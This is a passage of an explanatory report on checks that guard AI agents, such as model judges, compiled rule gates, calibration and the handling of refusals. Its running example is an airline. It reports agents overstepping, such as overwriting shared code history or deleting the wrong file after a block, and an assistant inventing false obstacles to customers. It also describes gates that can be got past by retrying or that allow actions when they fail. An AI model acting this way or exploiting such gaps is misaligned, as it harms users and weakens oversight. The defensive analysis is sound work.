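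1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ ≈ 1%.

Without a judge, about 18% of runs (1 − 0.99²⁰) would contain a violation. The judge therefore prevents most violations, but it interrupts nearly every run. In 10,000 steps, it would block 95 of the 100 violations and 990 of the 9,900 permitted actions, so 91% of its blocks would be false. The false-block rate would have to be about 0.5% per step for nine in ten compliant runs to finish uninterrupted.

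Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads one email to a hotel will probably misread the next one in the same conversation, which would concentrate the false blocks in fewer runs. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that an agent may propose a different action after a block.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the gate blocks an action if either of two such judges flags it. By Ray's bounds, the gate will miss between 0% and 5% of violations and block between 10% and 20% of permitted actions.

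### Ray's trade-off frontier

Ray asks how low the false-block rate can go for a given miss rate. The lowest rates form a frontier that no rule using the same information can beat. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, a rule can reach this frontier by first blocking the scores that are most common among violations relative to permitted actions, then working down the ranking until the miss rate falls to the given level.

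For the invented email judge, this ratio is 80/10 = 8 for a high score, 15/20 = 0.75 for a medium score and 5/70 ≈ 0.07 for a low one. Suppose the airline accepts 10% misses. The gate blocks all high scores, which leaves 20% misses, and then blocks two thirds of the medium scores, chosen at random:

misses = 5% + ⅓ × 15% = 10%

false blocks = 10% + ⅔ × 20% ≈ 23%

Blocking low scores instead would stop far more harmless emails for each violation caught. So if the airline wants 10% misses and fewer than 23% false blocks, it needs a better judge or more information, because adjusting the threshold won't help.

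Ray proves that more information can never make the best possible rule worse, but a particular judge may use it badly. When Anthropic tried giving the judge in Claude Code the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the judge got worse at catching unauthorised actions. When the judge saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest unauthorised actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on giving the judge the user's messages and the tool calls.

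The frontier describes a single decision. If blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, the trade-offs over a whole run can differ between two applications with identical judges.

### A guarantee that may require blocking everything

In practice, nobody knows a judge's exact error rates. Ray therefore uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets the threshold from examples. The airline collects n known violations and chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability that a run contains a missed violation. For runs of H steps, the method works like this:

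1. Have the judge score the n violations, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate k = (n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down.
3. Use the kth lowest score as the threshold.
4. If k is 0, block everything.

This works for a single step (H = 1) because a new violation that resembles the examples is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The gate misses it only if it scores below the kth lowest example, which puts it in one of the lowest k places. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. For a longer run, each step gets an equal share of δ, so the probabilities add up to at most δ.

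The method makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it needs many examples of violations. To keep misses at 5% for a single step, the airline needs at least 19. With 18, k = 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to 0, so the airline must block everything to meet the guarantee. For a run of 20 steps, δ is divided by 20 and the airline needs 399 examples. It can avoid this division by calibrating on complete runs, but these must then resemble its future runs as a whole.

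With a poor judge, blocking every action can also be the only way to meet the guarantee, which doesn't limit false blocks. On Ray's 60 labelled tool calls, with a target of at most 10% misses, a 0.5-billion-parameter model met the target only by blocking every action. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family met it on average while blocking 3% of the permitted calls.

The guarantee holds on average over many calibrations, so one unlucky set of examples can produce a threshold with a miss rate above δ. It also fails if future violations differ from the examples. Text that a judge reads can make it miss more violations, and calibration on ordinary violations doesn't account for this.

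### A test of 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo, of which 97 were users' requests and 35 were attackers' goals. He rated each judge by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random violation a higher score than a random permitted item. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Their AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Larger models weren't consistently better, and no judge was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google with an AUC of 0.813.

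Ray then calibrated each judge on half of the items and tested it on the other half. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, all 23 judges had to block everything, because the method needs 19 violations and half of the 35 available is fewer than that. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the permitted items. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so the test doesn't confirm that it met the target.

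These figures are probably a poor guide to how judges perform in a working application, because the items were instruction strings, not full tool calls with their arguments and history. Some of the attackers' goals also look like ordinary requests unless one knows who wrote them, which the judges couldn't see. The results still show why a company should calibrate a judge on its own actions, and collect many more than 35 violations before it promises a low miss rate.

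### NOMOS's gate against a dialogue-reading verifier

Yu and colleagues, who work at the company Corners, compared their own gate with their own reimplementation of a verifier in the style of PolicyGuard. The gate applies fixed rules that a compiler extracts from the written policy. The verifier is a judge that reads the dialogue before each call that would change something. Both guarded the same kind of agent on 50 airline tasks from *τ²-Bench*, with five attempts at each:

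| Result | NOMOS gate | Dialogue-reading verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Model calls made by the check | 0 | 347 in 250 conversations |

Neither difference in success was statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that fixed rules make an agent better at its job. However, fixed rules are a cheaper and faster way to guard an agent. The verifier added 74% to the average time, while the gate took about 3 microseconds per decision.

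The verifier also depended on a strong model. When Yu and colleagues ran it on a local model, the agent solved only 16.0% of tasks on all five attempts, half as many as with the gate. This matters for an airline that doesn't want to send its customers' conversations to an outside provider. PolicyGuard's developers might have built a better verifier than the one tested, though, and task success is only an indirect measure of how many violations each check let through.

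### Claude Code's Auto Mode

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which suggests that many approved them without reading. Auto Mode replaces the user with a judge:

1. Fixed rules allow actions with little potential for damage, such as reading files or editing files inside the project.
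2. For everything else, a model gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick verdict is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons in writing before it decides.

The judge reads a written policy, and users can change the parts that define which places to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. Because the judge doesn't see the agent's own messages, the agent can't talk it into an approval. Anthropic measured the effect of the second look on its own data:

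| Check | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real unauthorised actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Over 20 independent steps, a false-block rate of 8.5% would interrupt 83% of harmless runs, while a rate of 0.4% would interrupt 8%. The second look makes the system much more convenient, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

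In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrote the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions, but each new wording did more harm than good.

Auto Mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on August 14, 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic defended the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while Auto Mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell as they handled more requests, to only about 5% after 50 or more.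 They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real developers. Still, the gap is wide enough that a model judge probably does better than a person who has to approve every command.

Anthropic has also improved the judge by giving it more facts. Before the agent uploads code, the program now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted and passes the answer to the judge. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks before and after a round of such changes, and the judge's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the planted instructions succeeded against Claude models in Auto Mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence of how well the judge works.

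### Tether against Auto Mode

Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, compared Auto Mode with their own system, Tether, which applies fixed rules to a program's requests to the operating system. They used an open-source implementation of Auto Mode with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. They ran it once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions. Recall is the share of attack runs that a check stopped:

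| Benchmark and measure | Tether | Auto Mode, default | Auto Mode with the written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest, recall | 100% | 86.9% | 82.4% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, false positives | 2.3% | 35.3% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena, recall | 100% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| LinuxArena, false positives | 5.0% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Both, recall | 100% | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Both, false positives | 4.7% | 9.7% | 3.5% |

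The written policy cut Auto Mode's false positives by almost two thirds, mainly by allowing file edits that the task explicitly permitted but the default rules had blocked. Overall recall fell slightly, though, because the judge was inconsistent about web addresses not on the policy's approved list. Auto Mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts under either set of rules, and its verdict on the same run could change between tests.

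The comparison favours Tether because of the selected attacks and the tuned policy described earlier. The judge also received the policy in Tether's notation with a short explanation, and might have done better with a plain English version. Even so, on LinuxArena the judge with the written policy missed 2 of 145 attacks and raised about a third as many false alarms as Tether.

Sistla and colleagues also estimate that 28% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22% of those in LinuxArena require a model to inspect the content, for instance to spot malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. For these runs, they suggest adding a trusted model that classifies what the agent is doing and passes the result to the fixed rules. Tether's guarantees would then hold only if the model classified the action correctly.

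## Turning a written policy into tested rules

A gate applies a wrong rule as reliably as a right one, so its decisions depend on how accurately someone translates the policy's prose into a rule. The airline's eligibility sentence is already a list of conditions, but one of them is ambiguous. Suppose a customer asks to cancel P4L8, an economy return ticket bought three weeks ago without insurance, and the airline has cancelled the flight home but not the flight out. One of the listed grounds is that "the airline cancelled the flight", and the policy doesn't say which flight.

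### From a sentence to a formula

The programmer splits the sentence into conditions, finds the data that each one needs, and lists the cases on which sensible readers could disagree:

| Condition | Data | Question | Owner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part flown | Status of each flight | Does a missed flight count as flown? | No |
| Booked within 24 hours | Time of purchase | Does a later change restart the clock? | No |
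| Airline cancelled the flight | Status of each flight | Is one flight of a return trip enough? | Yes |
| Business class | Cabin of each flight | Is one business-class flight enough? | No, all must be |
| Reason covered by insurance | The assessor's recorded decision | What if nobody has assessed it yet? | Not covered until then |

The policy's owner, here the head of customer service, has to answer these questions. A programmer who answers them alone is making policy, and probably nobody will notice. The Python function shown earlier reads the field `cancelled_by_airline`, and whoever wrote the code that fills this field has already chosen an answer for P4L8. The owner should also correct the written policy to say "the airline cancelled at least one flight in the booking", because employees and the agent's prompt still rely on it.

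One such choice can change how large a problem appears. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change. Yu and colleagues found that if every change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of an unguarded agent's calls to make changes broke the policy. If one "yes" covers several changes announced together, the figure for the same conversations is 36.8%.

With the owner's answers, the rule becomes

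eligible = ¬flown ∧ (age ≤ 24 h ∨ n ≥ 1 ∨ business ∨ covered),

where age is the time since purchase and n is the number of flights in the booking that the airline has cancelled. P4L8 has n = 1, so the customer may cancel it.

### NOMOS's four passes

An airline with five rules can do all this by hand. For a long policy, a model can write the first draft. NOMOS, the system whose gate Yu and colleagues compared with a model verifier, compiles a policy in four passes:

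1. A program splits the document into clauses and notes the section each came from.
2. A model matches each clause to a condition for blocking, from a fixed list, and names the tools that the rule should guard. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. A program checks every candidate rule against the tools' definitions, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps those that most of the five runs produced.
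4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of every repair and rejection.

People did much of the work in advance by preparing a fixed list of 34 conditions for three domains, along with the code that evaluates them. One condition is `cancellation_ineligible`, so the model only had to match the eligibility sentence to it instead of translating the sentence into a formula. The question about P4L8 would have come up while a person was writing the code for that condition.

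| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected as defective | 24 | 2 |
| Dropped for lack of votes | 3 | 1 |
| Merged with duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Another five candidates in each domain needed a repair, so 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail ones had defects. The 79 candidates yielded only ten rules, mostly because so many were duplicates. Coverage of the policy is a better measure than yield. The model found candidates in 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Yu and colleagues also replayed the unguarded agent's calls through hand-written rules. The compiled rules blocked 97.4% of the airline calls that the hand-written ones blocked, and 80.5% of the retail calls. Two retail clauses had no compiled rule, including the one that limits where a refund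 may go.

One defective rule would have stopped every retail customer at authentication. The model derived it from a clause about authenticating the customer at the start, and it blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. NOMOS found the defect by checking which tools can satisfy a rule's condition, and it removed those two from the list of tools the rule blocked. Another candidate rule would have required the customer's approval to look up a flight's status.

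When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks for a separate batch of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't function. These tests used Gemma 4 26B, which a company can run on its own servers. A larger commercial model, which cost $1.02 for the airline policy, made similar mistakes. One of its rules required authentication in a domain with no authentication tool, and would have blocked every call.

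NOMOS mostly checks rules one at a time, so two rules can each pass even when they can't both be satisfied. A repair can also change what a rule means. On a set of workplace-chat tasks, NOMOS replaced one condition with a broader one that fitted the tools. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### Soteria's validation by people

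He, Desai and colleagues (*SOTERIA*, 2026) also let a model write the first draft, but they rely on people to check it. The model reads the policy and the tool definitions, then writes formulas about the order of tool calls and the data passed between them. People inspect each formula and add any that are missing. They also go through the policy clause by clause to confirm that each rule about changing data has at least one formula, provided a program can enforce that rule from the tool calls.

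One of their airline formulas says, in slightly simplified notation:

for every call c that cancels a booking, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same booking and returned "no flights flown".

The formula doesn't limit how long before the cancellation the check can happen, so the trace still complies if the customer boards in between. NOMOS's static checks can't catch this problem, because they establish only that a rule can function, not that it means the same as the clause. They also don't identify clauses that the model skipped, which is the purpose of Soteria's clause-by-clause review.

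Soteria's method takes people's time whenever the policy changes, and people make mistakes too. He and colleagues report that agents under Soteria conformed fully to the specifications on 207 tasks, but this means only that the agents obeyed the formulas people had approved. An airline could reasonably use both methods, with a program to find rules that can't work and a person to find rules that are wrong or missing.

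### Well-formed and correct translations

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's translation runs but has the wrong meaning. Models translated descriptions of planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a formal language for such tasks. A separate program called a planner can then search for a solution.

A program tested whether a translation was correct by comparing it with a reference version. It turned both into graphs of objects and facts, added any facts that the goal implied, and looked for a one-to-one matching between the objects. This method accepts a translation that uses different names or states the same goal differently.

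| GPT-4o's translations | Share |
|---|---|
| Valid PDDL | 96.1% |
| Solvable by a planner | 94.4% |
| Correct | 24.8% |

Roughly seven in ten translations therefore described a solvable task that differed from the one in the text. The equivalent for the airline would be a rule that runs without error but has 48 hours where the policy has 24.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck of the field, citing a range of 24.8% to 34.2% from a planning benchmark. This is limited evidence, because the benchmark tested GPT-4o, an old model, and used planning tasks rather than safety rules. The survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty.

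*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes the translation, then a parser, a planner and other programs check it. A model acting as critic also compares it with the original text. If anything fails, the first model receives the findings and tries again, up to three attempts in total. In the main experiments, which used GPT-4.1 mini, translations that passed every check still often differed from the reference, especially for tasks involving time or quantities. Rosa and colleagues report the same pattern for two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

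Some of these differences may be harmless. For many tasks, Rosa and colleagues could compare only the stated facts, so they counted an equivalent goal written in another form as a mismatch. The gap between passing checks and being correct still seems to exist in newer models, though the 24.8% figure for GPT-4o doesn't show how large the gap is now.

### Tests with known answers

A mistranslated rule usually runs without crashing, so the airline has to test whether its verdicts are right. The most useful test cases lie just on either side of a boundary. The table below gives some for the new version of the eligibility rule, all with economy tickets and no insurance. Unless the table says otherwise, the customer has flown no part of the booking and the airline has cancelled none of it.

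| Booking | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Bought 23 hours 59 minutes ago | Allow |
| Bought exactly 24 hours ago | Allow |
| Bought 24 hours 1 minute ago | Refuse |
| Bought three weeks ago, changed this morning | Refuse |
| P4L8: one of two flights cancelled by the airline | Allow |
| The same, but the customer has flown out | Refuse |
| Time of purchase missing, no other ground | Refuse |

The expected verdicts must come from the policy and the owner's answers. If the programmer or a model works them out from the code, the tests will repeat the code's mistakes.

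This rule is also small enough to test completely. Once other code has determined whether each of the five conditions holds, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible cases. The rule should refuse the 16 in which the customer has flown, refuse the one in which the customer hasn't flown but has no ground for cancelling, and allow the other 15. A script can test all 32 instantly, and the policy's owner can read through the list.

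A program can find other mistakes without expected verdicts by searching for rules that can never fire or that contradict one another. As explained earlier, it is guaranteed to give an answer only if the rule language is restricted. In the retail domain, one rule requires an order to be pending and another requires it to be delivered. If both apply to the same tool, the tool can never run. When NOMOS loads the rules, it looks for such conflicts and removes the tool from both rules. The tool can then run, but without either restriction, so a person should decide what the policy intended.

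*Agentproof* (2026) applies this kind of search to whole workflows, which many agent frameworks store as a graph of steps. In a test on 18 workflows, 5 had structural defects, such as dead ends and exits that no path reaches, and 10 lacked the human approval step that the check required. *Agentproof*'s small rule language could express all 15 of the test's rules about order, and checking took less than a second even for graphs with 5,000 steps.

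The workflows were curated, so the test doesn't show how common such defects are in practice. The check would also do little for the airline, because its assistant chooses the next tool freely and has almost no fixed graph to examine.

### Replay on past traces and review of refusals

A rule can pass every structural check and still block the work it was meant to regulate. NOMOS turned the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule for a telephone company that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company needs to send them.

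Yu and colleagues detected this by replaying recordings of an unguarded agent. NOMOS flags a rule for a tool if the rule would refuse at least 90% of that tool's calls in runs that the benchmark scored as successful. In those runs, this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The rule's condition also guarded the tool for restoring a customer's phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls, so Yu and colleagues could keep that half of the rule.

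The 90% threshold catches only gross mistakes. One airline rule stayed below it despite refusing 5 of the 6 bookings made in successful runs. Those refusals may be correct, because the rule requires a separate "yes" for each change. A successful run can also contain a forbidden call that the benchmark didn't penalise. After a refusal, the recording continues unchanged, whereas a real agent would respond.

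People should therefore read a sample of each rule's refusals, either directly or after a model has reviewed them. Yu and colleagues had a model review 109 refusals from the replays. It judged 57 of the refused calls to be permitted, but 48 of those judgments depended on whether one "yes" can cover several changes. The records supported the gate in six of the other nine cases. The last three were the false refusals of cabin upgrades mentioned in the previous section.

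Those three occurred because NOMOS attached the policy's rule that "basic economy flights cannot be modified" to the tool that changes flights. That tool also changes the cabin, which another clause allows for basic economy. The hand-written rules had the same fault, and they agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals in the airline recordings.

### Versions and a trial that only logs

The airline should store the rule, the policy sentence, the owner's answers and the tests together, and give them a new version number whenever any of them changes. The gate's records already include this number. If somebody later asks why the airline let a customer cancel P4L8, an employee can look up the version and find who decided that one cancelled flight was enough. NOMOS repeats most of its checks whenever it loads a file of rules, which protects against hasty manual edits.

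Version 14 of the eligibility rule refused K7R2. The airline now runs version 15 alongside it for two weeks. Only version 14's verdicts take effect, and version 15's are just logged. Suppose the assistant proposes 4,000 cancellations and the versions disagree on 31, all of which employees read. In 29, the airline had cancelled one flight of a return trip, which is the case version 15 was meant to change. In the other two, the airline had moved a flight by an hour, which the booking system records as a cancellation and a new flight. Nobody had asked the owner about that case, so the owner needs to decide it and the airline needs to add two tests before version 15 takes over.

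A completely new rule has no earlier version to enforce during its trial, so any violations go through. That may be acceptable for a formatting rule. For a refund rule, an employee should decide, until the trial ends, whether to approve each call that the new rule would refuse.

### Rules learned from an agent's failures

Rules can also come from an agent's past behaviour. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model agents in text-based simulations of tasks such as science experiments and online shopping. In one simulated experiment, the agent has to select the thermometer before the object to measure, and the wrong order can end the run immediately.

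MetaAct gives a model recordings of failed and successful runs, and the model fills in one or more of six templates. One template requires a certain kind of action to come before another, and a second forbids repeating an action that changed nothing. A program turns the result into a gate and replays the recordings through it. The gate passes if it

- blocks at least one action in at least 30% of the failed runs,
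- blocks at most 15% of the actions that had an effect, counting successful runs and the better failed ones, and
- has a block rate of at most 10% on successful runs alone.

If the gate fails, the model gets examples of what it wrongly blocked or missed and tries again, for up to three rounds. The successful runs are essential, since rules learned from only failed runs wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful runs in an early test on the simulated shop.

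With the final gates, the share of runs containing a violation fell from 70% to 0% in the science tasks and from 40% to 1% in the shop. Putting the same rules in the prompt as advice left these shares at 70% and 39%. As in the LeanGuard tests, the rules that blocked violations were also used to count them, so the agents' task scores, which rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points, are better evidence.

An airline would need stricter limits on false blocks. It would also need to label its recordings first. The simulations score each run, but in an airline's unlabelled recordings the forbidden cancellation of K7R2 would look like a success, so a program that learned from them would learn to permit it.

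MetaAct also has a monitor that retires a rule if it has proved unhelpful after four uses. Only 2 of the 23 rules for the science tasks reached four uses, so the monitor did not affect the reported results.

### Rules that produce their own evidence

Retiring a bad rule is harder when the rule controls which evidence the program collects. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, studied this with small neural networks, not language models, that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. A program derived rules of the form "in this situation, push left" from each network's actions. Once the network had taken the same action in a situation at least 8 times and on at least 70% of its visits there, the program adopted the rule and forced that action from then on. Every 50 practice runs, it derived the rules again from everything recorded so far.

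Suppose a network has pushed left on 8 of its 10 visits to some situation, and the program adopts "push left" as a rule because 80% is enough support. The program then forces a left push on the next 90 visits. The rule's support rises to 98%, but the increase is not evidence that pushing left is a good idea.

Liu trained eight networks and derived the rules six times for each. The program never withdrew a rule, because forced actions can only add support and the program never discards old counts. It also never changed the action a rule forced. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from actions the rules had forced. Three networks did better with the rules and five did worse, and the average score fell from 327.0 to 271.6 out of a possible 500.

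An airline could create the same loop without a neural network. Suppose its fraud team notices that customers with two recent refunds often make false claims, and the gate starts refusing them a third. Later records will then contain no third refunds to honest customers. If the team counts each refusal as an attempted fraud, the rule will appear more justified every month.

To avoid this, the team should not use the gate's own verdicts as evidence for its rules. Employees can investigate a random sample of refused claims, since the application records refused proposals too. For small amounts, the airline could also pay a few randomly chosen claims that the rule would refuse, then check how many were honest.

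## What to do when a rule is broken

So far, the gate has usually refused any action that broke a rule. The airline could instead log the violation and let the action through, replace the action with a permitted one, ask a person, undo the action afterwards or stop the run. The choice depends mainly on how often the rule is wrong, how much harm a violation does and whether anybody can reverse it.

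### Logging, refusing and giving a reason

Logging alone makes sense when a rule is new or unreliable, or when a violation does little harm. Reddy and colleagues found that one of their four airline gates was right all 161 times it fired, while another was right only 5% of the time. A gate that is nearly always wrong should only log until somebody repairs it. Logging doesn't stop real violations, though, and it helps only if somebody reads the log.

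A refusal prevents the violation, but the agent may repeat the call or try something worse. In one test by Yu and colleagues, the gate refused to let an agent delete file 11, which the user had asked it to delete, and the agent deleted file 1 instead. The gate allowed this because the user's request contained a 1, though only as a list number. In two other runs, the gate refused every change the agent proposed, 82 in all, until the conversation exceeded the model's context window. A limit on refusals would have ended both runs sooner.

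The wording of the refusal affects what the agent does next. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, gave four small open models different notices after blocking 1,839 of their proposals. In every case, something had changed that made the action unsafe, so trying again was always wrong:

| What the notice contained | Models that tried again |
|---|---|
| The record has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of it | 48.2% |
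| The record has changed, with its current contents | 26.6% |
| A condition for the action has failed, with the current contents | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the current contents and explaining that a condition had failed. Naming the condition added another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points that Zheng and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest meaningful difference. The notice for K7R2 should therefore be "booked three days ago, no ground for cancellation" rather than "booking unavailable".

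A refusal can also include guidance on how to correct the call. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent the failed condition, advice written for that rule and a list of the data it should take the arguments from. A program then checks the revised call.

Giving the agent a reason can backfire, because the agent may pass it on to the customer. A customer who learns that insurance doesn't cover the reason they gave may invent another. But forbidding the agent to explain itself can be worse. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) tested a GPT-4o banking assistant that could not open the billing page a customer wanted. In 360 turns with honest replies available, it never invented a technical fault. When its instructions ruled out more of those replies, it invented obstacles in 6 of 8 long sessions. It told one customer about a slow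 hand-off to a "billing module" that its prompt never mentioned.

The instructions seem to have built up from level to level, so these sessions probably also included earlier hints that the assistant could make excuses. But the assistant had invented nothing when given only those hints. The test covers one older model, but the remedy takes little effort. Developers can let the agent say that the airline's policy forbids the action and tell the customer whom to contact.

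### Substituting, undoing and stopping

Substitution suits cases where a similar action would still give the customer what they want. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such an action and proves that the policy permits it. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, the program can propose 40 instead, provided the task allows a smaller amount. In a test on recorded refusals, it found replacements for 88 of 252 calls that had been refused because of their arguments, in a median of 2 milliseconds. LeanGuard doesn't yet use the program in live runs.

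The proof covers the policy, but a programmer still has to define which changes preserve the customer's intention. Suppose the airline owes a customer $100 but only $50 remains under the refund cap. Paying $50 is a reasonable substitute if the application records the other $50 as a debt and the agent mentions it. Otherwise, the customer loses $50 even though the log shows a permitted refund.

Undoing an action works well when the action can be fully reversed and does little harm in the meantime. An airline can restore a changed seat preference, but it can reinstate a canceled booking only if nobody has taken the seat, and it can't unsend an email. Delaying an action for a few minutes is often better than reversing it, because a payment that hasn't gone out is easy to cancel.

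Stopping the run is appropriate when an agent seems to be following planted instructions or keeps proposing forbidden calls. But it may leave a task half finished, for example with the old flight cancelled and no new one booked. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires that no new tool call or model request start after a user presses Stop. If the program exits unexpectedly during a call, the log must show one result for that call, or the conversation must wait for a person to determine what happened.

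Tool errors need similar care. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes Cedar rules for a medical-records agent that forbid further tool calls after a tool error. They also forbid repeating a write, because the first attempt may have taken effect despite the error. The ban on repeats would prevent the airline from paying a refund twice, but the ban on all tool calls would also stop the assistant from checking whether the first refund went through. The airline should therefore exempt lookups.

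### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, run out of time or lack a field it needs. The application then has to allow or refuse the action without a verdict. Let p be the probability that the action breaks the rule, H the harm if it does, and D the cost of delaying a legitimate action. Allowing is better only if

p × H < (1 − p) × D.

Suppose an airline's refund check crashes and the airline must decide whether to allow or refuse a refund. If 1% of refunds break a rule, a wrongful refund costs $300, and delaying a valid one costs $2, then allowing costs an average of $3 and refusing costs $1.98, so the airline should refuse. If a violation costs only a dollar of an employee's time to correct a form, allowing is much cheaper. The calculation changes if a customer can make the check crash, because the refund is then far more likely to break a rule than one in ordinary traffic.

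In Reddy and colleagues' program, if a gate raises an error, the program records it and runs the call anyway, so that faults in the gates don't cause new false blocks. That makes sense in an experiment on whether gates help agents finish tasks. But at a real airline, a booking with a malformed date could crash the eligibility check, and the assistant could then cancel the booking even if the policy forbade it.

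A component that allows actions when its check fails can also keep later components from refusing them. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) reports an example in Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. An optional component asks a model whether a call complies with a security policy. It returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Two later guards would refuse the call if they received an error, but the component has already replaced the error with an ordinary permission.

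Missing data can also let through a call that should be blocked, even if nothing crashes. In NOMOS, a rule that requires a fact blocks the call if the fact is missing, while a rule that forbids something lets the call through. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer to write rules about confirmations and authorisations as requirements.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a gate that an agent can get past by retrying. The gate blocks a forbidden write, and a verifier then reconsiders which tools the agent may use. In one recorded case, the verifier added the tool the agent needed, and the retry succeeded. But after a refusal, the gate stays off for the rest of the turn, whether or not the verifier has approved anything. This is presumably so that a mistaken refusal doesn't leave the agent stuck. When the testers forced ten more forbidden writes in each of 13 cases, all 130 went through. Retries also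 went through after the verifier had crashed.

Counting attempts is useful if reaching a limit sends the case to a person. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) sets a retry limit for each tool, such as three for recording an identity verification, and escalates the case when a tool reaches its limit. The program checks the count before anything else, so no other step can override the escalation.

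### Changes between the check and the action

A correct verdict can become wrong before the action happens. Suppose the gate approves the cancellation of booking P4L8, and the assistant spends four minutes confirming it with the customer. During that time, the customer might board a flight, which makes the cancellation forbidden, or a colleague might record a meal preference, which makes no difference. A gate that blocks the cancellation whenever the booking has changed will block it in both cases.

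Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens with commit guards, which check an action at the moment the database writes it. They used sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting access. A script proposed the correct action, and another process usually changed something just before the write. Some changes made the action unsafe. Others updated the record harmlessly or changed only an unrelated note. Each guard made 3,520 decisions, 1,600 of them after a harmless change:

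| When the guard refuses | Refusals after harmless changes | Unsafe writes, all decisions | Safe completions, all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| The record has changed | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| A condition for the action no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column counts any valid final state, including those the other process produced. The 80% depends on the mix of test cases. That guard refuses after every harmless change to the record and ignores changes elsewhere, so four fifths of the harmless changes must have been to the record. In separate runs with random timing and sixteen processes making changes, its refusals of safe actions rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. The guard would probably also refuse many safe actions in a busy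 booking system, where most updates are routine.

Rechecking the conditions is better, but it works only for conditions someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval. The guard that rechecks conditions let all five actions through, while the guard that looks for any change to the record stopped three.

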